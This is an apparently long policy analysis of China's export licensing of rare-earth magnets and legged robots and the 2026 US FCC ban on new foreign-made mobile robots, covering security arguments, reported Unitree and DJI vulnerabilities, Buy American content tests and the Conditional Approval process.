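Export licensing can give a government more influence than a ban because the ministry can treat each customer differently. It can approve magnets for a European carmaker and delay them for an American robot company. It also learns who the customers are, since exporters must document the end user and purpose. Customers waiting for a delayed shipment have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, because officials can release it at any time.

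Delay alone can disrupt production. Yi reports that under guidance published in Beijing on 2 December, the ministry should normally decide on a legged-robot application within 45 working days (about nine weeks), not counting time for some special reviews. China's general rules for dual-use exports set the same limit, so it applies to magnets too. A factory with a month's stock could stand idle for five weeks even if the ministry met its deadline and approved the sale. The $12 billion minerals stockpile that the Trump administration announced would last about 60 days, according to Tom's Hardware, which is slightly less than the time allowed for one decision.

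China's leverage also depends on how much its own companies lose in sales. Assuming, roughly, that a humanoid uses 4 kg of magnets at $100 a kilogram, refusing an export licence costs Chinese companies $400 in sales and can stop production of a robot worth tens of thousands of dollars. Refusing to sell the actuators for the same robot would cost them about $22,000, by Morgan Stanley's estimate. American buyers could also find most other parts of an actuator outside China more easily than the magnets. This may be part of the reason China restricts exports of magnets but not humanoid actuators.

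Quadruped robots give China little leverage over the United States. Chinese firms shipped over 90% of the nearly 35,000 quadrupeds sent to buyers worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, as cited by Yi, a share well above the industry ministry's figure. But American buyers can turn to Boston Dynamics or to ANYbotics of Switzerland, and a power company that cannot get a robot dog can use a human inspector for another year. Washington has also already barred new Chinese models, so a Chinese refusal to sell them to Americans would mostly duplicate the American ban.

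### How the leverage wears away

Refusing export licences loses sales for China's robot makers, which depend heavily on foreign customers. Unitree earned 732 million yuan abroad in 2025, or 44% of its main revenue, up from 88 million in 2023. Its shares fell 8% the day after the announcement.

Unitree's direct exposure looks much smaller than that. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial quadrupeds will bring in about 10% of the company's revenue in 2026, including sales within China. If foreigners buy 44% of these robots, the same share as for Unitree's products overall, exports that need a licence would make up only about 4% of revenue. Much of the fall in the share price may therefore have come from the general drop in robot stocks that day or from fear that China will widen the rules.

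Smaller companies have more to lose, such as Deep Robotics, a Hangzhou company that sells heavy quadrupeds for inspection and firefighting. In 2025 it sold 681 of its X-series robots at an average of 287,500 yuan, bringing in about 196 million yuan, over half its revenue. Its foreign sales grew by about 500% that year. AgiBot's quadruped affiliate, which ships about 40% of its robots abroad, is also exposed. A power company that wants spare parts and repairs for ten years may hesitate to choose a supplier that needs official permission for each delivery. Yi suggests Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics could gain customers as a result, though Chinese companies would keep their advantages in cost and speed of development.

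Beijing seems to have taken these costs into account when choosing its targets. The hardware rule does not cover humanoids, the part of the industry that China most wants to grow. Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan for Unitree in 2025, compared with 698 million from quadrupeds.

New foreign suppliers are the larger long-term threat to China's leverage over magnets. Whenever China refuses exports, or credibly threatens to, it gives customers a reason to sign long contracts elsewhere. Japanese customers did so after 2010, and high European prices for dysprosium now reward producers outside China. But a magnet plant takes years to build, so China's leverage should remain strong at least until MP Materials opens its large plant, planned for 2028. It should last longer for dysprosium and terbium if little of either is separated outside China. If Beijing let the October 2025 rules return, their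 controls on processing equipment would slow new suppliers but also convince more governments to fund them.

Evasion also weakens licensing, but unevenly. After China barred antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, Reuters found that American antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither country mines much of it. Magnets are small and hard to trace outside China, so dealers could send them through third countries too. Exporters would risk punishment under Chinese law for illegal diversion.

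A heavy robot dog is harder to smuggle, since it has a serial number and needs repairs and updates from its maker. A company could more easily avoid the controls legally by limiting the export version of a fast quadruped to 19 km/h, much as Nvidia designed slower chips for China to stay within American limits. The duty to declare products that come close to the thresholds suggests that Chinese officials expect this. Slowing a robot that could still climb a 30 cm step would not be enough, because a robot is controlled if even one feature exceeds its limit.

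Software is the hardest export to control. Unitree has published much of its code for training robots online, and foreign developers already have copies. A licence requirement can affect only what Chinese companies release next. If it makes them publish less, foreign laboratories will have more reason to build on American tools.

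## The national-security case for domestic production, and the objections

Advocates of building robots in the United States usually present four security arguments together. The first is that a foreign supplier can cut off parts, and China's delays in licensing magnet exports are good evidence of this. The others are that a hostile government could spy through a connected robot or take control of it, that a country at war needs factories it can turn to military production, and that robots are becoming weapons. These arguments call for different remedies, and a domestic factory is clearly the best remedy for only one of them.

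The US government relies mainly on the first two arguments. In July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a national security determination on foreign-made robots, which led to that month's ban on new models. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes the determination's two main findings, that foreign robots create a supply chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and that they pose a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety.

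### A supplier could cut off parts

According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), the agencies argue that a few countries increasingly make the world's advanced robots and their actuators, grippers, batteries and sensors, and that some of these countries have disrupted American supplies during past disputes. Robbins (2026), who heads AUVSI, a trade association for robot and drone makers, told the House science committee in April that magnets were one of the clearest examples. He added that companies can't change hardware as quickly as software because a new part often requires redesigning and recertifying the machine.

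If American factories depended on Chinese parts, a president might hesitate to defend Taiwan or impose sanctions for fear of losing the supply, even if Beijing had never stopped a shipment.

The evidence that China will restrict exports is strong, but the damage it could do by withholding robots is limited so far. Robots that a factory already owns keep working when imports stop, at least until they need spare parts. Few of the robots in American factories come from China. Robbins (2026) told another House committee in July that China supplied about 4% of American industrial robot imports in 2024, or roughly $30 million worth. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, attributes the American trade deficit in industrial robots mainly to decades of specialisation by close allies. The argument about a cut-off therefore mostly concerns parts, especially magnets.

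Robbins nevertheless asked Congress in July to restrict finished Chinese robots first and to study components before deciding what to do about them, since American manufacturers could need years to replace the Chinese parts. That makes sense for his members, but it would leave in place the dependence on Chinese components, which Beijing can exploit most easily.

One way to judge how much non-Chinese supply is worth is to treat its extra cost as an insurance premium. It is worth paying if

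p × L > C

Here p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the extra cost per year of avoiding Chinese supply. Suppose American companies make 100,000 humanoids a year, sell them for $50,000 each, and would lose half a year's sales, or $2.5 billion, in a cut-off. On the same assumptions as before, non-Chinese magnets would add about $1,600 to the cost of each robot, or $160 million a year. That is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off is above 6.4% a year, and after the events of 2025 it seems to be. Non-Chinese actuators, at Morgan Stanley's estimated price gap of $36,000 per robot, would add $3.6 billion a year, which is more than the loss from a cut-off.

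Lost sales are only a rough measure of the harm, because they overstate the loss to robot makers, who would also spend less on parts, and leave out the harm to customers who need the robots. But the premium for actuators is more than 20 times the premium for magnets, so magnets would remain the better buy even if these figures were quite far off.

### Spying and remote takeover

Like a hacked laptop, a hacked robot can expose data, but it can also move around a building, map it and pick things up. At a House hearing in March 2026 (Fenkell, 2026), Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics said that a compromised robot gives attackers "eyes and hands" throughout sensitive sites. Since 2025, researchers have disclosed several serious security flaws in Chinese robots, most of them in Unitree's.

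In April 2025, researchers found an undocumented way to reach the cameras and controls of Unitree's Go1 robot dog over the internet without the owner's permission. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it intentional, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree replied that newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure system and were unaffected. Somebody probably added the access path on purpose, but not necessarily for spying. Jonathan Roberts, an Australian robotics professor quoted in *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*, says that technicians generally need such access to repair robots remotely.

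In September 2025, another group showed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four newer Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. OODA Loop's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that an infected robot could then infect others nearby. This appears to be the "humanoid botnet" that the agencies warn about in the determination. The researchers did not report an actual outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real-world spread would depend on how owners set up, update and run their robots.

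**Data sent to China, September 2025.** An audit by the security company Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 robot sent operating data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user, according to Particle News' *Researchers expose UniPwn flaws letting hackers seize Unitree robots and spread infections*. The data could include sound, images and maps. OODA Loop reports that the transfers may be deliberate, which is plausible because software rarely sends data on a schedule by accident. But manufacturers also collect data to find faults, and the audit did not show that a Chinese government agency had received any. Unitree says that its robot data stays in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the audit unless the company has since changed its system or means other data.

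In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the education version of Unitree's G1, one of them starting from Bluetooth range. Unitree had said the previous September that it had completed most of its fixes for the earlier flaws. The Hacker News could not confirm which software release, if any, fixed the new ones (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). This is good evidence of poor security at Unitree, but we can infer little from it about the company's intent.

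**Household robots, early 2026.** The determination also cites a flaw that gave access to live video, sound and floor plans from thousands of homes. This seems to be the case Robbins raised at the March hearing, in which a Spanish engineer gained control of about 7,000 robot vacuums made by the Chinese drone company DJI. The flaw was more likely due to carelessness than espionage, since a spy agency would hardly want a backdoor that strangers could find, but it would have been just as useful to a spy.

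These cases show that attackers could use widely sold robots as cameras or take control of them. They don't show that the Chinese government planted or used a flaw, or that American robots are safer. Researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, so more expensive robots may have flaws nobody has looked for. Malchano told Congress that he knew of no comprehensive government study, and asked for one. The determination followed four months later, but outside researchers had already published the incidents that The Decoder describes from it.

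The argument based on Chinese law does not depend on any known flaw. Robbins points out that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese companies to help state intelligence services and to keep that help secret. Even a company that is honest now could therefore be ordered to help later. Malchano adds that it can be practically impossible to rule out tampering by a robot's own manufacturer.

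Some evidence suggests that Chinese intelligence wants the kind of map a robot makes. Robbins told the science committee that Chinese intelligence agents had used lidar to survey American military sites in the Philippines. In that case, though, the spies deployed the sensor themselves rather than hacking a commercial robot.

Fenkell raised a similar worry about training data. Someone could in principle tamper with the data so that a robot misbehaves in certain situations, and building and programming the robot in the United States would not remove this risk. Scale AI's internal estimates are that China has about 90% of the commercially available data for training robots and produces it 60% more cheaply than American companies can. Scale AI sells training data and would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors, so figures from another source would be better.

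### Factories for a long war

In March 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026) announced a commission on manufacturing robots. Its chairs include the senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. The commission aims to make American manufacturing capacity a "durable national security asset". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) expects the defence industry to become more reliant on automation.

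In a long war, an army uses up its stocks and then depends on what its country's factories can make. The United States converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War because it already had the buildings, machine tools and skilled workers. A government can't assemble those quickly, and the allies that might supply weapons could be fighting too.

American factories have few robots. Robbins told the science committee that China installed 276,288 industrial robots in 2023 while the United States installed 37,587, and that only 8.3% of American manufacturers use robots. SCSP finds that the United States is also well behind in industrial capacity, talent and the market for robots.

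These figures are evidence that the United States uses too few robots, not that it makes too few. A missile factory with Japanese robot arms can work as fast as one with American ones, as long as spare parts keep arriving. The quickest way to strengthen the defence industry would therefore be to buy more robots from any reliable country.

The case for making the robots at home depends on whether their factories could switch to weapons. Robot motors, batteries and drive electronics are similar to those in drones, and Malchano cites a Ukrainian claim that drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets. A plant supplying 10,000 humanoids a year, each with 28 body actuators, would make 280,000 motors. If it could switch to making as many of the smaller, faster motors that drones need, it could supply 70,000 four-rotor drones a year, but Ukraine uses millions. The leading American humanoid makers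 together shipped at most 1,500 robots in 2025, which is equivalent to enough motors for about 10,000 drones, and only if all the motors were American.

This argument is much stronger for parts factories than for final assembly, because a plant that only assembles robots from Chinese actuators would have little to convert to wartime production in a war with China.

### Robots as weapons

In November 2026, a robot dog fired alongside Salvadoran soldiers in Haiti, the clearest recent case of an armed robot in a real operation. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* does not name the robot's maker, so the case is evidence about how robots are used but not about China.

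The same article describes a humanoid robot from Norinco, a Chinese state-backed weapons company. In footage from early December 2026, the robot appears to crawl under barbed wire and drop a mock explosive charge alongside four-legged "robot wolves". It is unclear whether the humanoid acted on its own or how many Norinco has built.

The Chinese military has used robot dogs. Robbins cites an army video of a Unitree robot dog firing an automatic rifle, and training exercises in which robot dogs launched rockets. Malchano cites reports that armed robot dogs, some made by Unitree, took part in joint exercises with Cambodia. These military links help explain why the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

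Americans have armed Chinese robots too. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket from a Chinese-made quadruped that was on sale online. The American company Throwflame sells a robot dog with a flamethrower, and Malchano says the robot is obviously a rebranded Unitree. Boston Dynamics' robots help armies deal with improvised bombs, and one was shot while working for the police.

These cases leave little doubt that people can turn a commercial legged robot into a weapon. But outside Haiti, the armed robots appeared only in exercises, demonstrations or a shop, and none of the cases shows that robots affected the outcome of a fight. The agencies go further in the determination and describe ground robots as becoming central to modern warfare, for supply and protection as well as attack. Malchano also expects agile robots with AI to become more important to armies, and points out that even consumer drones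 can be decisive in warfare.

If he is right, the US military will need suppliers it can trust in wartime. Restricting the civilian market is an indirect way to get them. An FCC fact sheet (2026) states that the July ban does not affect federal purchases, so the ban can help the military only by bringing more business to American manufacturers.

The ban would also do little to hold back Chinese military robots. Unitree's worldwide revenue was only about $250 million, according to Robbins, and American customers provided a fraction of it. A Morningstar analyst told the Associated Press that losing the American market would not materially slow China's development of humanoids, because Chinese companies have a large manufacturing base at home and other export markets.

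### Could security rules do the job?

A government worried about hacking could regulate robot software, wherever the robot comes from. It could require independent tests, quick repairs of known flaws, and a setting that stops a robot from sending data abroad. In *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*, Anton van den Hengel, an Australian machine-learning professor who runs a robot software company, says that how securely data is stored matters more than where. Roberts points out that phones, cars and smart home devices already collect similar information.

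Supporters of a ban reply that a laboratory can test only the software it is given. The maker can send out a different version the next day, and Chinese law could force it to. This is a good objection to a single test before sale, but a weaker one to a rule that lets an American company check every update before release, or that keeps robots off the internet. Neither rule would reliably catch tampering in a chip, so a military base or power station might still reasonably refuse any robot from a company under Chinese control.

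The US Commerce Department already has a rule for internet-connected cars that depends on who controls the maker and applies to links with China or Russia. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the FCC's robot ban instead depends on where a robot is made. The ban therefore covers a new German robot, even though no Chinese law applies to its maker, while a Chinese-designed robot could escape it if it were built in Ohio mostly from American parts.

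Companies could evade a rule based on who controls them by selling under other brands. Robbins wants any such rule to cover affiliates and licensing partners. Tracing those ties would take work, but so does determining where every part of a robot was made.

A robot made in the United States can also be insecure. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, Chinese hackers disguised attacks on American infrastructure by taking over private routers. Many were old models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear that no longer received security updates. RAND warns that very capable AI in agile, dexterous robots could create serious vulnerabilities, though it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks in many settings. That danger comes from what the robots can do, so it would be much the same in American-made ones.

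American production has one security advantage. A US court can order an American company to hand over records or pay damages, and regulators can force a recall. But these powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't replace a security standard.

According to The Decoder, The Verge found that applicants for an exemption from the ban are asked to say where their robot was designed and built and to commit to American production, but are asked nothing about security. That may be slightly overstated, since the law firm Sidley notes that applicants must give the origin of the onboard software, and another firm, Taft, advises them in *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements* to have cybersecurity information ready. Still, knowing where software comes from doesn't replace testing it, and a robot that counts as American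 doesn't need an exemption.

### Dearer robots and slower automation

If reshoring other industries depends on cheap automation, more expensive robots could hinder it. On Morgan Stanley's estimates, a humanoid without Chinese parts costs about $84,000 more to build. For an employer paying $40 an hour, that equals 2,100 hours of labour, or about a year of one person's work. A robot that worked at half a person's speed on a single shift would need two extra years to pay for itself, so many factories would put off buying one.

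So far the effect on American factories should be small, because the ban exempts fixed robot arms and few of those come from China. Warehouses are more exposed, because the ban covers mobile robots like the ones that carry goods for Amazon.

University laboratories probably bear the cost first. Boston Dynamics' Spot led the American research market for robot dogs from 2020 to 2022, but Malchano says cheaper Chinese models, mainly Unitree's, took over that market within 12 to 18 months. Unitree advertises its small R1 humanoid at $5,900, while van den Hengel says people struggle to buy similar American technology even at four to five times the Chinese price. A laboratory that could have bought five robots may get only one, and will train fewer students on it.

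Robbins thinks this is a reason to act early. Students go on to buy the robots they learned on, developers write software for the most common model, and each sale makes a later ban more expensive. Worldwide humanoid shipments more than quintupled between 2024 and 2025. If the number of Chinese robots in American use grew fivefold each year, replacing them would cost 25 times as much after two years. He is probably right that a ban would cost less now than later, but his argument for acting early holds only if a ban is the right policy. A ban would also deprive Americans of the benefits of cheap robots, and that loss would grow each year.

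He also argues that every Chinese robot working in America produces data that improves Chinese AI. This can't matter very much at present, because most humanoids work in China and, if Scale AI's estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies already have far more training data than anyone else.

### Is it protectionism?

The people making the security case often stand to gain from it. Boston Dynamics lost customers to Unitree, AUVSI represents American robot makers, and Scale AI competes with Chinese data suppliers. Moolenaar welcomed the ban because it "strengthens our nation's robotics industry" as well as protecting the country. The Morningstar analyst said the ban shields American developers from price competition. These interests are a reason to look closely at whether the policy fits the threat, though they don't make the security claims false.

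The ban fits an industrial aim better than a security one in several ways. It covers robots from allies. Retailers can keep selling any model the FCC has already authorised, even one with a published security flaw, while a new and more secure model from Germany needs the Pentagon's approval. Companies seeking that approval must state how many people they will hire, how many square feet of factory they will add and how much they will invest. Sidley describes this as industrial policy.

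Robot vacuums are a partial exception. Nearly all of them come from China, and even the Roomba brand now has a Chinese owner, so there is hardly an American industry to protect. The household flaw of 2026 also gives the government a real security reason to include them, but it could have addressed that risk with a security standard, at much less cost to buyers.

Robbins rejects the charge of protectionism. He says China allocated more than $20 billion in robot subsidies in late 2024 and early 2025, state companies buy from firms they partly own, and restrictions only restore fair competition. The subsidies are real, but his claim that Chinese companies sell below cost is harder to accept for Unitree, which has a gross margin of about 60%. State help could account for part of that margin. Even so, unfair subsidies are a trade problem, and a tariff would address them more directly than a finding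 about hacking risks.

AUVSI, the American industry's main lobby, favors a narrower ban than the one the government imposed. Five days before the determination, Robbins told Congress that "our allies are not the threat" and asked it to protect allies' products by law.

The charge of protectionism is more damaging to the argument about hacking than to the argument about wartime production. Someone worried about hacking has no need to protect American factories from German ones, so a policy that does so looks suspicious. Someone who wants factories in case of war is openly asking for protection or subsidies, and the question is whether the extra capacity is worth the price.

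### Which remedy fits which threat

| Threat | Remedies that fit best | What American factories add |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier withholds parts | Stockpiles at first, then allied or domestic suppliers | A lot for magnets, less for gears and bearings |
| A robot spies or an attacker takes it over | Software rules, independent tests, and limits on Chinese-controlled makers at sensitive sites | Little, unless the rules also cover software |
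| Weapons factories can't expand | More robots in factories, and plants that can switch to military parts | Most of the benefit, if they make parts as well as assembling robots |
| Opposing armies use robots | Military orders from trusted American and allied makers | Secure repairs, spare parts and extra output in wartime |

Stockpiles are the cheapest of these remedies and the quickest to set up. They would cover the months that a new supplier needs to start deliveries, but they can't supply a long war or prevent hacking. Software rules are also fairly cheap, and they would protect people who already own Chinese robots, which a ban on new models would not do.

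Buying from allies would address most of the risk that China cuts off supplies in peacetime, and it would cost less than American production. Allied supply would be less dependable in a war over Taiwan, when fighting could close shipping routes from Japan and South Korea as well as from China. German suppliers would be safer from that danger, but they could not make up for all the lost supply. The security case for domestic production is therefore strongest for parts that both robots and weapons need and that would be hard to import during a Pacific war, starting with magnets and motors.

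## The American ban on new foreign-made robots

Washington's main measure so far is a ban on new models of foreign-made mobile robots, not on magnets or motors. The FCC enforces it through the system it uses to approve radio equipment. Nearly every electronic device gives off some radio energy, deliberately or not. Virtually all such products need FCC authorisation before a company can import, market or sell them in the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

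### From a finding of risk to a ban on sales

The ban rests on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which leaves the judgement about risk to security agencies and the enforcement to the FCC. It took effect in four steps:

1. On 27 July 2026 the group of agencies convened by the White House told the FCC that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk, because suppliers could cut them off and hackers could take them over.
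2. On 28 July an FCC bureau added these robots to the Covered List. The FCC cannot list equipment on its own initiative, and the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) concludes that a valid determination obliges it to act.
3. FCC rules forbid the agency to authorise anything on the list, and every applicant must certify that its product is not on it.
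4. Without an authorisation, nobody can legally import, market or sell the robot. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* warns of fines, seizure and, for wilful violations, possible prosecution.

The Covered List used to consist mostly of named companies, such as Huawei. The robot entry instead applies to a type of product and a place of production, so a Japanese or American company that builds robots abroad is refused authorisation for new models just as Unitree is. The entry had no transition period, so a company that had stock of a new model on 28 July but did not yet have authorisation for it could not sell any of that stock.

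### What the ban covers

The definition of an advanced robotic device has four conditions, and a robot must meet all of them:

- It moves around on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

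These conditions are easy to meet, because Bluetooth is fast enough to pass the connection test and the software can run on a distant server. The definition therefore covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots and delivery robots. The FCC has confirmed that it also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers that meet the conditions, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

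The American ban is much wider than China's new export rule, but both cover heavy robot dogs. A new Chinese model could require Beijing's permission for export and still be barred from the American market.

Fixed industrial arms are exempt, as are cars, trains, underwater vehicles and medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs. Drones have their own entry on the list. Morrison Foerster advises caution with borderline products, such as a nominally fixed robot that workers can move.

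The ban also does not apply to robots that people already own, sales to the federal government, or models that the FCC authorised before 28 July. Nor does it cover parts sold on their own, so an American company can still import Chinese actuators, although they count against its robot in the domestic-content test.

Older models can stay on sale, but their makers have little freedom to improve them. Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded listed equipment from the usual procedure for changing an authorised product. Sidley notes that, without further relief, the rule would have blocked even security patches. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029, but it does not allow hardware changes.

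The ban's effect will therefore grow over time. A Chinese company can keep selling a robot it designed in 2025 and updating its software, but it may be unable to upgrade the battery or radio. Humanoid designs change quickly, so a 2025 model could look very outdated by 2028.

The software waiver lets Chinese makers fix the flaws that researchers have published, which owners badly need, but it also leaves a hostile maker able to send harmful code through updates. The FCC probably chose the smaller risk, since thousands of robots that nobody was allowed to fix would be easy targets for any attacker.

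### The Buy American test

The determination treats a robot as foreign-produced unless it would be a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules, which Washington wrote for its own purchases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.101 General* sets two conditions. The maker must manufacture the product in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components:

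D / (D + F) > 0.65

Here D is the cost of the domestic components and F is the cost of the foreign ones, including any of unknown origin. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's FAQ, gives the later threshold as 70%, but the ban refers to the regulation, which sets it at 75%.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.003 Definitions* (2026) sets the cost of a part the robot maker buys as its price plus transport and any import duty. For a part the robot maker produces itself, the cost is the full manufacturing cost, including a share of factory overhead but no profit. The cost of assembling the finished robot does not count, so a company cannot pass the test by paying more for American assembly.

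Suppose a company in Ohio builds a humanoid with $18,000 of foreign computers, sensors and other parts, and has only the actuators left to buy. Morgan Stanley put the price of a set at $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and $58,000 from others.

| Actuators | Domestic parts | Foreign parts | Domestic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, $22,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 0% | Fails |
| Japanese, $58,000 | $0 | $76,000 | 0% | Fails |
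| American, $58,000 | $58,000 | $18,000 | 76% | Passes, even in 2029 |
| American, $40,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 | 69% | Passes until the end of 2028 |
| American, $22,000 | $22,000 | $18,000 | 55% | Fails |

Perversely, a robot can pass the test because its American parts cost more. The robots in the last three rows could be identical, with the same actuators from the same American factory, yet only the expensive version is legal. With $18,000 of foreign parts, the American actuators must cost more than about $33,400 for the robot to pass at 65%, and more than $54,000 at 75%.

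An American actuator maker that cuts its costs could therefore push its customers' robots below the domestic-content threshold. If costs fall 15% each time total output doubles, a $58,000 set of actuators costs $49,300 after one doubling. The robot's domestic share then drops to 73%, which is too low for 2029. In practice, foreign parts should get cheaper too, and the robot maker could buy more of its other parts at home. But the rule still gives a company close to the threshold little reason to bargain with its American suppliers and good reason to choose the cheapest foreign sensors it can find.

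Import duties make the test harder to pass because they raise the cost of foreign parts. A 25% duty on the $18,000 would lower the share in the best case from 76% to 72%, even though the robot would contain the same parts.

Whether a humanoid passes usually depends on its actuators. Foreign components must make up less than 35% of the total, and McKinsey puts actuators at 40 to 60%, so a typical humanoid fails if all its actuators are foreign. Even American actuators may not be enough. At the midpoints of McKinsey's ranges, actuators and frame together make up about 62% of the cost of the parts, short of the required American share of more than 65%. Adding an American battery pack raises the share to about 70%, which would be enough for two years.

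Parts from allied countries do not count as domestic under the determination. Sidley notes that the Pentagon's version of the Buy American rule counts components from countries with which it has defence purchasing agreements, but the determination does not use that version. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly German and Japanese parts might therefore qualify as domestic when the Pentagon buys it, but still be illegal to sell to a warehouse.

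The robot rule is looser than the FCC's March 2026 ban on foreign routers, according to Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters*. The router ban applies if any major stage of production, including design, took place abroad, whereas the robot rule can allow a robot from a Chinese designer.

### Chinese magnets in American actuators

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the whole cost of an actuator made in the United States counts as domestic, even if its magnets are Chinese. The regulation defines a component as something that goes "directly into an end product", so a robot's actuator is a component but the magnets inside it are not, and their origin is not considered.

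Closing this gap would change very little, because the test measures cost. At the earlier estimate of $400 a robot, magnets are about half a percent of the $76,000 of parts in the passing example, so a robot whose magnets all came from China could still score over 99%. The ban puts strong pressure on companies to replace Chinese actuators, which they can do at extra cost, but almost none to replace Chinese magnets, the parts Beijing can most easily withhold.

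The same logic might let a company import motors and gears from China, assemble them into actuators in Ohio, and count the actuators as domestic. The company would have to claim that this assembly amounts to manufacturing, and the regulation's definitions do not specify how much work is enough. It would also bear the risk of being wrong, because it has to certify to the FCC that its robot is not covered.

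Two robots with the same parts could also be treated differently because of their design. If engineers build a motor and gear directly into the robot's thigh rather than into a separate actuator, each may count as a component, and a Chinese one would then be foreign.

### Does the exception for off-the-shelf goods apply?

The Buy American rules contain a waiver that could undo much of the ban. The government drops the 65% test for commercially available off-the-shelf goods, which are products that the public buys in substantial quantities and federal agencies buy in the same form. These goods only have to be manufactured in the United States. If the waiver covered robots under the ban, a company could ship a complete set of Chinese parts to Ohio, build the robot there and sell it as domestic.

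Lawyers have read the rule differently. Morrison Foerster says the component test does not apply to products that qualify as off-the-shelf. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) also describes the test as generally waived for such goods, while stressing that the place of manufacture still matters. This reading has a good basis in the text, since the determination adopts the federal definition without excluding the waiver. But according to K&L Gates, the FCC's own guidance requires American components to exceed 65% for a robot to qualify, and mentions no exception.

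The waiver's wording also fits the ban badly. The Federal Acquisition Regulation waives the test for "acquisitions" of off-the-shelf items, but the ban does not concern government purchases. A new robot would have trouble qualifying anyway, because it cannot have sold in substantial quantities before the FCC lets anyone sell it. The government took a strict view of the category when it wrote the waiver into its purchasing rules. In its explanation, published on GovInfo, it rejected a request to relax the condition that products be sold "without modification", because Congress had put those words in the statute.

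The waiver therefore probably does not cover a new robot made from Chinese parts, although the FCC could still decide that it does. A company that built a factory assuming the waiver applies would be taking a large risk.

### Conditional Approval

A maker whose robot fails the Buy American test can ask for a Conditional Approval, which takes the robot off the Covered List. Only the Pentagon, officially the Department of War, can grant one for robots. Makers of routers and drones can also ask the Department of Homeland Security.

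In its application, the company must name every owner with at least 5% of its shares, give the nationality of its directors, and disclose any influence or financing from a foreign government. It must also submit the robot's full bill of materials with the origin of each component, identify any part that has only one supplier, and explain why it does not already make the robot in the United States.

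The company must also present a plan, with dates, for American production over the next one to five years, including how many people it will hire, how many square feet of factory space it will add and how much it will invest. A corporate officer certifies the application, and the company then reports its progress every quarter. If it knowingly breaks the terms or misrepresents the facts, it loses the approval and can never apply again.

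Companies have to apply for approval by 1 January 2028. After that, newcomers will be able to sell a new model only if it passes the Buy American test. Morgan Lewis notes that one approval can cover a whole class of devices, such as those of a particular company, which should make an early application for a class more valuable than one for a single model.

The Pentagon's decisions are final, and it has no deadline for making them, whereas China's commerce ministry has a deadline for deciding on export licences. K&L Gates reports that backlogs followed earlier additions to the Covered List, and that a delay can keep a product off the market for months.

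Morrison Foerster's lawyers expect the Pentagon to weigh the product's security risk, the resilience of its supply chain, and the company's commitment to American manufacturing. They think a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to win approval, whatever it promises to build. By the summer, the government had granted approvals for other products mostly to companies from the United States and allied countries.

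On 20 November 2026 the FCC announced exemptions for 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or power inverters, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The companies pledged to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs. RYT9 gives no separate figure for robot makers, and their number could be small because the other three product groups also include many companies.

The average pledge is about $62 million and 66 jobs. That is plausible for a new assembly plant or a few production lines for parts, but far too little for a complete supply chain. It is also unclear how much of the $4.4 billion is investment that companies had not already planned. A company that had already decided to expand in Texas would include the expansion in its application. The quarterly reports should show whether the companies keep their promises, but not what they would have built without the ban.

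### Intel's factory vehicles

The ban's first important conflict with another reshoring policy involved Intel, whose American chip plants use automated guided vehicles (driverless carts). The vehicles are foreign-made and move on the ground, so the ban covers them.

Intel could keep using the vehicles it owned, but the FCC's July waiver allowed new software for older robots and not new hardware. Chip plants keep their equipment running for years by servicing and upgrading it. Hess (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, that Intel had asked the FCC for relief because it feared that its machines would get no equipment updates, which could hinder chip production in the United States.

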